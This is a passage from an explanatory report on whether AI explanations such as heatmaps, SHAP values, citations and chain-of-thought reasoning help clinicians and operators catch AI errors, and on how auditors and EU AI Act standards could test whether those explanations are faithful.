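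Each participant saw two cases without AI and six with an AI prediction. Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers also showed about half the participants, chosen at random, a heatmap on the chest X-ray.

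| What the clinicians saw | Change from baseline, percentage points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 73.0% |
| Sound model | +2.9 | 75.9% |
| Sound model with heatmap | +4.4 | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | 63.9% |

The team had designed the heatmaps to reveal the model's bias. For patients over 80, the heatmaps highlighted signs of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the model, and was surprised when they didn't.

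With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The experiment does not prove that heatmaps are useless, because at the top of that range they would have undone almost two-thirds of the harm. But the best estimate is that about four-fifths of the harm remained.

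To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician has to notice that it marks bone, know that the marks show what the model responded to, infer that the model is using the patient's age, and disregard its estimate. Jabbour said that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A clinician who does all this must still use her own judgement to diagnose a hard case. Pneumonia is also a plausible diagnosis in an 80-year-old who is struggling to breathe, so she may find the model's prediction sensible even when its basis looks wrong.

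The biased models reduced accuracy mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose conditions that patients did not have. The experiment was an online survey of clinicians who were younger than average and who treat patients rather than read X-rays for a living. Radiologists might have understood the heatmaps better.

Bad advice can mislead radiologists, however. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

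### Studies in which explanations raised accuracy

Other experiments have had better results. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, had no effect in six and made it worse in two.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7 percent when the AI also gave explanations modelled on a dermatologist's. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain from explanations was smaller in an experiment summarised in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI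 predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent, and adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further improvement. Only eight of the studies in that review, 15.7 percent, were rated at low risk of bias.

Accuracy can improve without people catching more errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave its participants only correct advice, so they had no AI errors to catch. In a study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with predictions alone. Hatherley and colleagues quote that study as finding that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions. But Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, report that participants with explanations overruled wrong outputs less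 often. Accuracy rose in both accounts, but they conflict on whether people caught more errors.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports separate results for right and wrong advice. Explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, people overruled it 40.0 percent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 percent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement must therefore have come from people accepting more of the right advice.

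### When a language model gives the reasons

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found the largest reported benefit from a language model's reasoning in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

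Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that seeing the model's reasoning helped radiologists identify its errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30.4 percent of the time, compared with 25.0 or 30.6 percent for those who saw the diagnosis without the reasoning, depending on whether the model's brief remarks were correct. The reasoning more clearly increased radiologists' acceptance of correct diagnoses.

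GPT-4 also got slightly more cases right when asked to reason, 16 of 20 instead of 15. The reasoning no longer had a significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was equally right or wrong for every group, but it did under a different statistical adjustment. The list of five diagnoses was the most dangerous format. Radiologists followed a wrong first choice in 63.3 percent of cases when the justification was correct and 80.0 percent when it was not. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options discourages doctors from thinking of others.

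Citations can also mislead people who read them. The physicians in the dermatology experiment had to judge whether each cited passage supported the model's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

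Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. The physicians often missed this distinction, even though the software had highlighted the relevant sentences and they had to rate every passage. A busy doctor would probably check less. The resistance figures rest on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Some questions may have both yielded persuasive passages and left physicians unsure, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference in resistance.

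Medical training offers some protection against being misled by an AI's explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment on skin disease with nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care physicians. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that participants saw the AI's prediction with only a confidence level, or with similar images, a heatmap or a language model's explanation. The language model's explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right, more than any other format, but reduced it when the AI was wrong. The effect was still present among physicians, but much weaker.

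*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not improve specialists' diagnoses. Biased suggestions removed much of this gain, and adding a chain of thought did not restore it.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that developers should stop presenting a chain of thought to users as an explanation. They point out that users may not reject a wrong answer even when the chain of thought faithfully shows how the model reached it. The evidence supports their view that a chain of thought is not a safeguard, but doesn't clearly support removing the reasoning. In the radiology experiment, the reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably more likely to accept wrong diagnoses, and it may have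 helped them accept correct ones.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what the researchers measured. The favourable studies mostly report overall accuracy with an AI that is usually right, so an explanation that makes people more willing to agree with the AI will improve accuracy. When researchers report results separately for cases where the AI's advice was wrong, explanations help little or not at all.

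The reader's ability to check the explanation probably matters too. A dermatologist can compare an explanation in dermatological terms with the lesion itself, while a heatmap over an image of bone is useful only to someone who knows how models fail. This would also explain why lay people were easier to mislead than physicians, who could check the explanation against their medical knowledge. However, this pattern comes from separate experiments whose tasks, models and participants differed in other ways.

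One way to test whether people use an explanation's content is to replace it with nonsense. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test. The researchers took the list of inputs behind each recommended insulin dose, randomly shuffled how much each input had supposedly contributed, and did not tell the clinicians. If shuffled explanations produce as much agreement as real ones, people are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. This can happen with citations. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which even randomly selected citations increased people's trust in a language model's answers.

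### What clinicians ask for

*Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of what health professionals want from medical AI. Most wanted reasons for the AI's output in each case, especially which findings had influenced it, and they often cited heatmaps and feature attributions as reasons to trust the AI. They also wanted tools that fit into the patient record system and their normal work.

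Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Each saw three explanations of the same prediction. Most preferred SHAP because its chart was easy to read. They valued counterfactual explanations for suggesting what to do, and found anchors, a kind of rule, too superficial. The researchers recommend a quick overview with more detail on request.

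Clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help. Clinicians cite heatmaps as a reason to trust AI, but heatmaps did little to help those given a biased model. SHAP did little better than guessing in tests by Bilodeau and colleagues. Counterfactual explanations appeal to clinicians because they seem to point to a treatment, but they describe only the model, and Haas and colleagues warn that using them to choose a treatment requires care. In the radiology experiment, participants rated all the formats about equally helpful, although those who saw step-by-step reasoning were more accurate.

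Interviews are better at showing what clinicians will have the time and patience to read. In a Greek study that Liu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians attached particular importance to the AI's certainty and reasoning when its diagnosis conflicted with their own. This preference also fits the experimental evidence. Such disagreements determine adoption and resistance, so a hospital could reserve detailed explanations for them.

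### Pilots, controllers and grid operators

None of these experiments tested pilots, air traffic controllers or grid operators, so they don't show whether explanations help when people have only seconds or minutes to act. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that aviation researchers were the first to describe automation bias, so it probably affects people in these jobs too.

The medical findings could understate how much explanations help operators. An air traffic controller who uses one tool every day could learn which explanations tend to accompany its mistakes, whereas the participants in most of these experiments saw only a handful of cases. The findings could also overstate the benefit, because a controller with ten seconds to separate two aircraft may not have time to read an explanation. A persuasive explanation would do harm if it led a grid operator to skip simulating a switching action.

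Researchers could use a control-room simulator to test directly whether explanations help operators catch errors. They could give trained operators a series of recommendations, some of which would overload a power line, and show explanations to half of the operators. They would then record how many bad recommendations each group rejected, how many good ones it accepted, and how long each decision took.

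### Warnings, confidence and deciding first

Another approach is to warn people that a particular output may be wrong without explaining how the system produced it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. The rating was an average across three language models from different families. This group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

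The trial is encouraging because it tested physicians on serious errors. But half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so the warnings had more errors to catch than they would in practice. If the other models make the same mistake, physicians may also see a green light for a wrong recommendation. The trial compared the warnings with plain advice, so it does not establish that they work better than explanations.

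A system can also show how confident it is. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, confidence was a better indicator of false alarms than heatmaps were. For language models that cite sources, Chanda and colleagues propose flagging answers for which the search found little, and marking whether a passage proves the answer or only concerns the same subject.

Hatherley and colleagues suggest making doctors wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. Recording a judgement first is not enough by itself, because physicians in the dermatology experiment did so and still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. However,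 Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which advice helped much less once doctors had formed a hypothesis, so deciding first may also make the AI's advice less useful.

If a hospital logs the doctor's first answer along with the AI's answer, the final decision and the diagnosis that later tests confirm, it can also calculate adoption and resistance for its own staff. It could then switch explanations on for some wards and off for others to see whether they lead staff to reject more of the AI's mistakes or just to agree with it more often.

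## Can an auditor tell whether an explanation is true?

A hospital that ran this comparison would learn how explanations affect its staff's decisions, but not whether the explanations are true. If nobody can detect a false explanation, a provider can meet a legal duty to explain by giving any plausible account.

An auditor can easily check some explanations, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression, which let her recompute the score. But a post-hoc explanation or a language model's account of its own answer is a claim about a model she cannot read, so she has to test it indirectly. Sovrano and colleagues divide faithfulness into parts that help to specify such a test. An explanation has no false positives if every input it names influenced the output, and no false negatives if every input it omits was irrelevant. It is complete if it covers the model's full rationale.

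### Removing the inputs an explanation names

An auditor can check for false positives by replacing the inputs the explanation names with ordinary values and running the model again. If the explanation is faithful, the output should change. To check for false negatives, she replaces the inputs the explanation omits instead, and the output should stay roughly the same.

In the two-input sepsis model described earlier, SHAP attributed 0.30 of the patient's risk to low blood pressure and 0.20 to high lactate. Substituting a normal blood pressure lowers the risk by 0.40, and substituting a normal lactate reading lowers it by 0.30. Blood pressure ranks first by both measures, so the explanation passes if the auditor compares only the ranking.

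The result depends on which values the auditor substitutes. If she takes them from a typical intensive care patient, who already has low blood pressure, replacing the blood pressure changes nothing, while replacing the lactate reading still lowers the risk by 0.30. The same explanation now fails the test. SHAP values computed with the intensive care patient as the reference would pass this test and fail the original one. Passing is therefore weak evidence if the provider used the same reference patient for both the explanation and the test. The auditor should choose the replacement values herself, to suit the question the explanation is supposed to answer.

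As with SHAP, replacing values can create inputs that never occur, such as impossible line loads, and the model's output may then change because the input is unrealistic. Duplicated information can instead hide a real effect. If a doctor's note repeats the potassium reading, a true statement that the model used the laboratory results would look false unless the auditor also deleted the results and the note together.

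### Trying the method on a model with known workings

An auditor can also test the explanation method on a model she already understands and see whether the explanation is correct. The hint tests on language models work this way, because the researchers planted the hint and so knew one cause of the model's answer.

Günther and colleagues trained a heart disease model made of 300 decision trees, each with a single test. Such a model is additive, so anyone can find the effect of age by changing a patient's age and rerunning the model. The SHAP values for age matched that effect exactly. They then used the same data to train a model with deeper trees, which can combine several inputs. This model produced the misleading chart described earlier, which suggested the wrong direction for the effect of age.

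SHAP therefore passed the test on one model but gave misleading explanations of another built for the same task. A good result on a known model shows that the method can work, but the product under assessment may be more complicated. An auditor could get more relevant evidence by asking the provider to train a copy of the product with a planted fault, such as a tendency to predict pneumonia in everyone over 80, and checking whether the explanations reveal it. The extra training run may be impractical for a large language model, and the real product may have a fault that nobody thought to plant.

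### Repeating the explanation after small changes

If a patient's heart rate were 101 instead of 100, the explanation of his score should normally stay much the same. Günther and colleagues call a patient's SHAP values locally stable if, for every input j and every patient x in a region around the original patient x₀,

|Φⱼ(x) − Φⱼ(x₀)| ≤ εⱼ

Here Φⱼ is the SHAP value of input j, and εⱼ is the largest difference the auditor will tolerate. She can run this test without knowing the model's internals.

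An explanation can fail because the model itself is unstable. SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and a fixed baseline. If each value stays within its tolerance across a region, the predictions there can differ from the original patient's by no more than the sum of the tolerances. With tolerances of 0.02 for lactate and 0.03 for blood pressure, the limit is 0.05. If the model gives the original patient a risk of 0.30 and a similar patient in the region 0.45, at least one SHAP value must change by more than its tolerance, even if SHAP describes the model accurately.

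An explanation can also pass a stability test and still be false. Software that gave "age" as the explanation for every patient would be perfectly stable, even if the model ignored age. The SHAP values in the misleading heart disease chart were also fairly stable.

These tests are better at exposing false explanations than at confirming true ones. An auditor has the best chance of confirming an explanation when its claim is narrow. She can check "with a lactate reading of 1.0, the score would have been 0.30" by running the model once, but "lactate was an important factor" is hard to settle because the answer depends on the comparison.

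### Ten methods scored against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to rank post-hoc methods by how well they meet the AI Act's requirements. They collected 30 surveys covering more than 100 explanation algorithms and kept the ten that appeared in at least ten surveys. They rated each method on seven properties, from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully present).

| Property | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| No false positives | 5 | 2 |
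| No false negatives | 5 | 2 |
| Completeness | 3 | 2 |
| Stability under small changes | 4 | 1 |
| Resistance to deliberate manipulation | 4 | 1 |
| Brevity | 3 | 3 |
| Level of detail | 3 | 2 |

The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers checked the drafts against the literature and changed every one. SHAP's top ratings apply to exactly computed values, and the researchers note that approximations can be less faithful.

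The articles do not mention faithfulness, so a legal expert on the team interpreted which properties each one requires. In the expert's interpretation, Article 86 requires an explanation to an affected person to be free of false positives and false negatives, stable, brief and somewhat resistant to manipulation, but the explanation need not be complete. Articles 13 and 14, in the same interpretation, require reasonable completeness and set no limit on length.

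To calculate a compliance score, the researchers divide each rating by 5 and average the required properties within three groups: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. They then average the groups. For SHAP under Article 86, the calculation is

- faithfulness: (1.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.00
- robustness: (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.80
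- complexity: 0.60
- compliance score: (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.80

LIME did not reach the top three for any provision. The last column applies the same formula to its ratings.

| Provision | Three highest scores | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86, explanation to the affected person | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Articles 13 and 14, information and oversight for deployers | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, partial dependence plots 0.65 | 0.30 |
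| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, partial dependence plots 0.70 | Excluded, because it explains only single outputs |

RuleSHAP imitates the model with a set of rules chosen using SHAP values. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average output changes as one input varies.

Averaging lets a strength in one group hide a serious weakness in another. Anchors came second for Article 86 despite the lowest possible rating for stability, because its short rules earned full marks for brevity. A patient could receive a concise explanation that changes the next time the hospital runs the software.

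Giving each method a single rating also ignores differences between the models it explains. The unstable SHAP values for age that Günther and colleagues found in the heart disease data came from a forest of trees of unlimited depth. With shallow trees, most patients aged about 43 had values between −0.3 and −0.1. SHAP's full marks for avoiding false positives and negatives are also hard to reconcile with Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that SHAP did little better than guessing at predicting how an output would change.

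Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings held. This doesn't test the ratings, which are more doubtful than the weights. They say the scores are meant to help practitioners choose a method, not to prove compliance. The ranking is a reasonable starting point for that purpose, but an auditor should not accept a score of 0.84 as evidence about a particular product.

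The researchers also suggest showing users simple rules while keeping SHAP diagnostics in the technical file. The auditor and the nurse would then read different explanations of the same system, so testing the one in the file would not establish that the nurse's was true.

### Cards that state where an explanation holds

The explanation cards proposed by Günther and colleagues give an auditor something more definite to test. One card concerns a loan application assessed by a decision tree, which the researchers trained on German credit data. The model has refused an applicant with no savings, and the card advises her to open a savings account and put in 100 Deutschmarks. It then lists the conditions:

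- The advice holds as long as she has more than 100 marks in savings and does not open a checking account.
- Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
- A new job or a change in the number of people she supports may alter the decision.
- The model refuses similar applicants for the same reason if they are under 26.5 years old, have no checking account and have savings below 100 marks. The same advice applies to them.

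The warning about the checking account is useful because someone who visits a bank to open a savings account might easily open both. She would not have learned from a counterfactual explanation alone that opening both could lose her the loan.

The software finds these limits by following the tree. Once the applicant has saved the money, her data lead to a branch that ends in approval, and the tests along that branch define a region in which the model approves everyone. If f is the model's score and t is the threshold for approval, then f(x) ≥ t for every applicant x whose values lie between the lower limits l and the upper limits u. An auditor can check the card by inventing applicants within the limits and running the model on them, since a single refusal would prove the card wrong.

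The limits are exact because the model is a decision tree, which the auditor could also read directly. For a neural network, the provider would probably have to estimate the region by testing many points, and could miss an exception between them.

The researchers' heart disease card is an example of such an estimate. It covers a region defined by the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, which is limited to men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160 and has limits on several other readings. The software changes each neighbour's age, reruns the model and draws the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction as dotted lines around the SHAP values. If the lines are close together, a doctor can read the chart as a rough guide to how age affects the prediction. The card states clearly that the chart does not show this effect when the lines are far apart.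 The lines come from a limited number of patients, so another man in the same region could still fall outside them.

Cards make the provider, rather than the reader, responsible for interpreting the chart. The provider has to run the extra analyses and state in writing which conclusions the chart supports. An auditor can then hold the provider to those statements.

The provider still writes the card and has an interest in a favourable result. Research cited by Günther and colleagues shows that a provider can make a biased model produce innocent-looking explanations. An auditor should therefore run the model herself on cases she has chosen and compare its results for different groups of patients, even if the explanations look clean.

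### What the standards offer assessors

How closely a notified body examines explanations will depend partly on technical standards. As Günther and colleagues explain, once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an annex to each listed standard will match its clauses to those requirements.

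The two most relevant drafts belong to the same series as the logging standard.

| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft, November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft; German consultation closed on 7 October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Explainability and interpretability | Published in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Vocabulary for transparency | Published in 2025 |
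| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing of AI | In development, July 2026 |

CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the delayed European standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They planned for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The October consultation left them less than three months to deal with comments on the oversight standard and still meet that target. The transparency standard was also still a draft in early November, according to VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026). The international entries come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

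CEN-CENELEC describes its transparency draft as a mixture of terminology, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector, so it would apply to both a sepsis score and a grid tool. The table of contents of its oversight draft is more specific, with clauses on how quickly a person must react and on systems for which real-time intervention is technically infeasible, which could matter for fast grid controls. Other clauses cover help with interpreting outputs, training material for overseers and testing for automation bias. The clause on bias testing is less than a page long, while the rules for remote biometric identification fill about two pages.

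None of the headings in the oversight draft mentions the faithfulness of explanations, and the public descriptions of the transparency draft mention no threshold for it, though one could still appear within a clause. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025) lists methods for evaluating explainability among the contents of that international document, but mentions no pass mark. The transparency vocabulary sets out consistent terms for disclosures "rather than prescriptive implementation steps", according to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025).

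A single pass mark for faithfulness would be hard to defend, because the result of a removal test depends on the values that replace the removed inputs, and the stability of an explanation depends on the model. A standard could instead require providers to state which conclusions an explanation supports, test those conclusions on cases the assessor selects, and report how often they fail. This would work better for a small risk model, which an assessor can run thousands of times, than for a language model whose answers vary and whose explanations may contain dozens of claims.

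The clause on automation bias could give assessors a second kind of evidence if it leads providers to measure how often users reject wrong outputs. But an assessor who tested only the users could approve false explanations, because users can do well with them, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the meaningless highlights.
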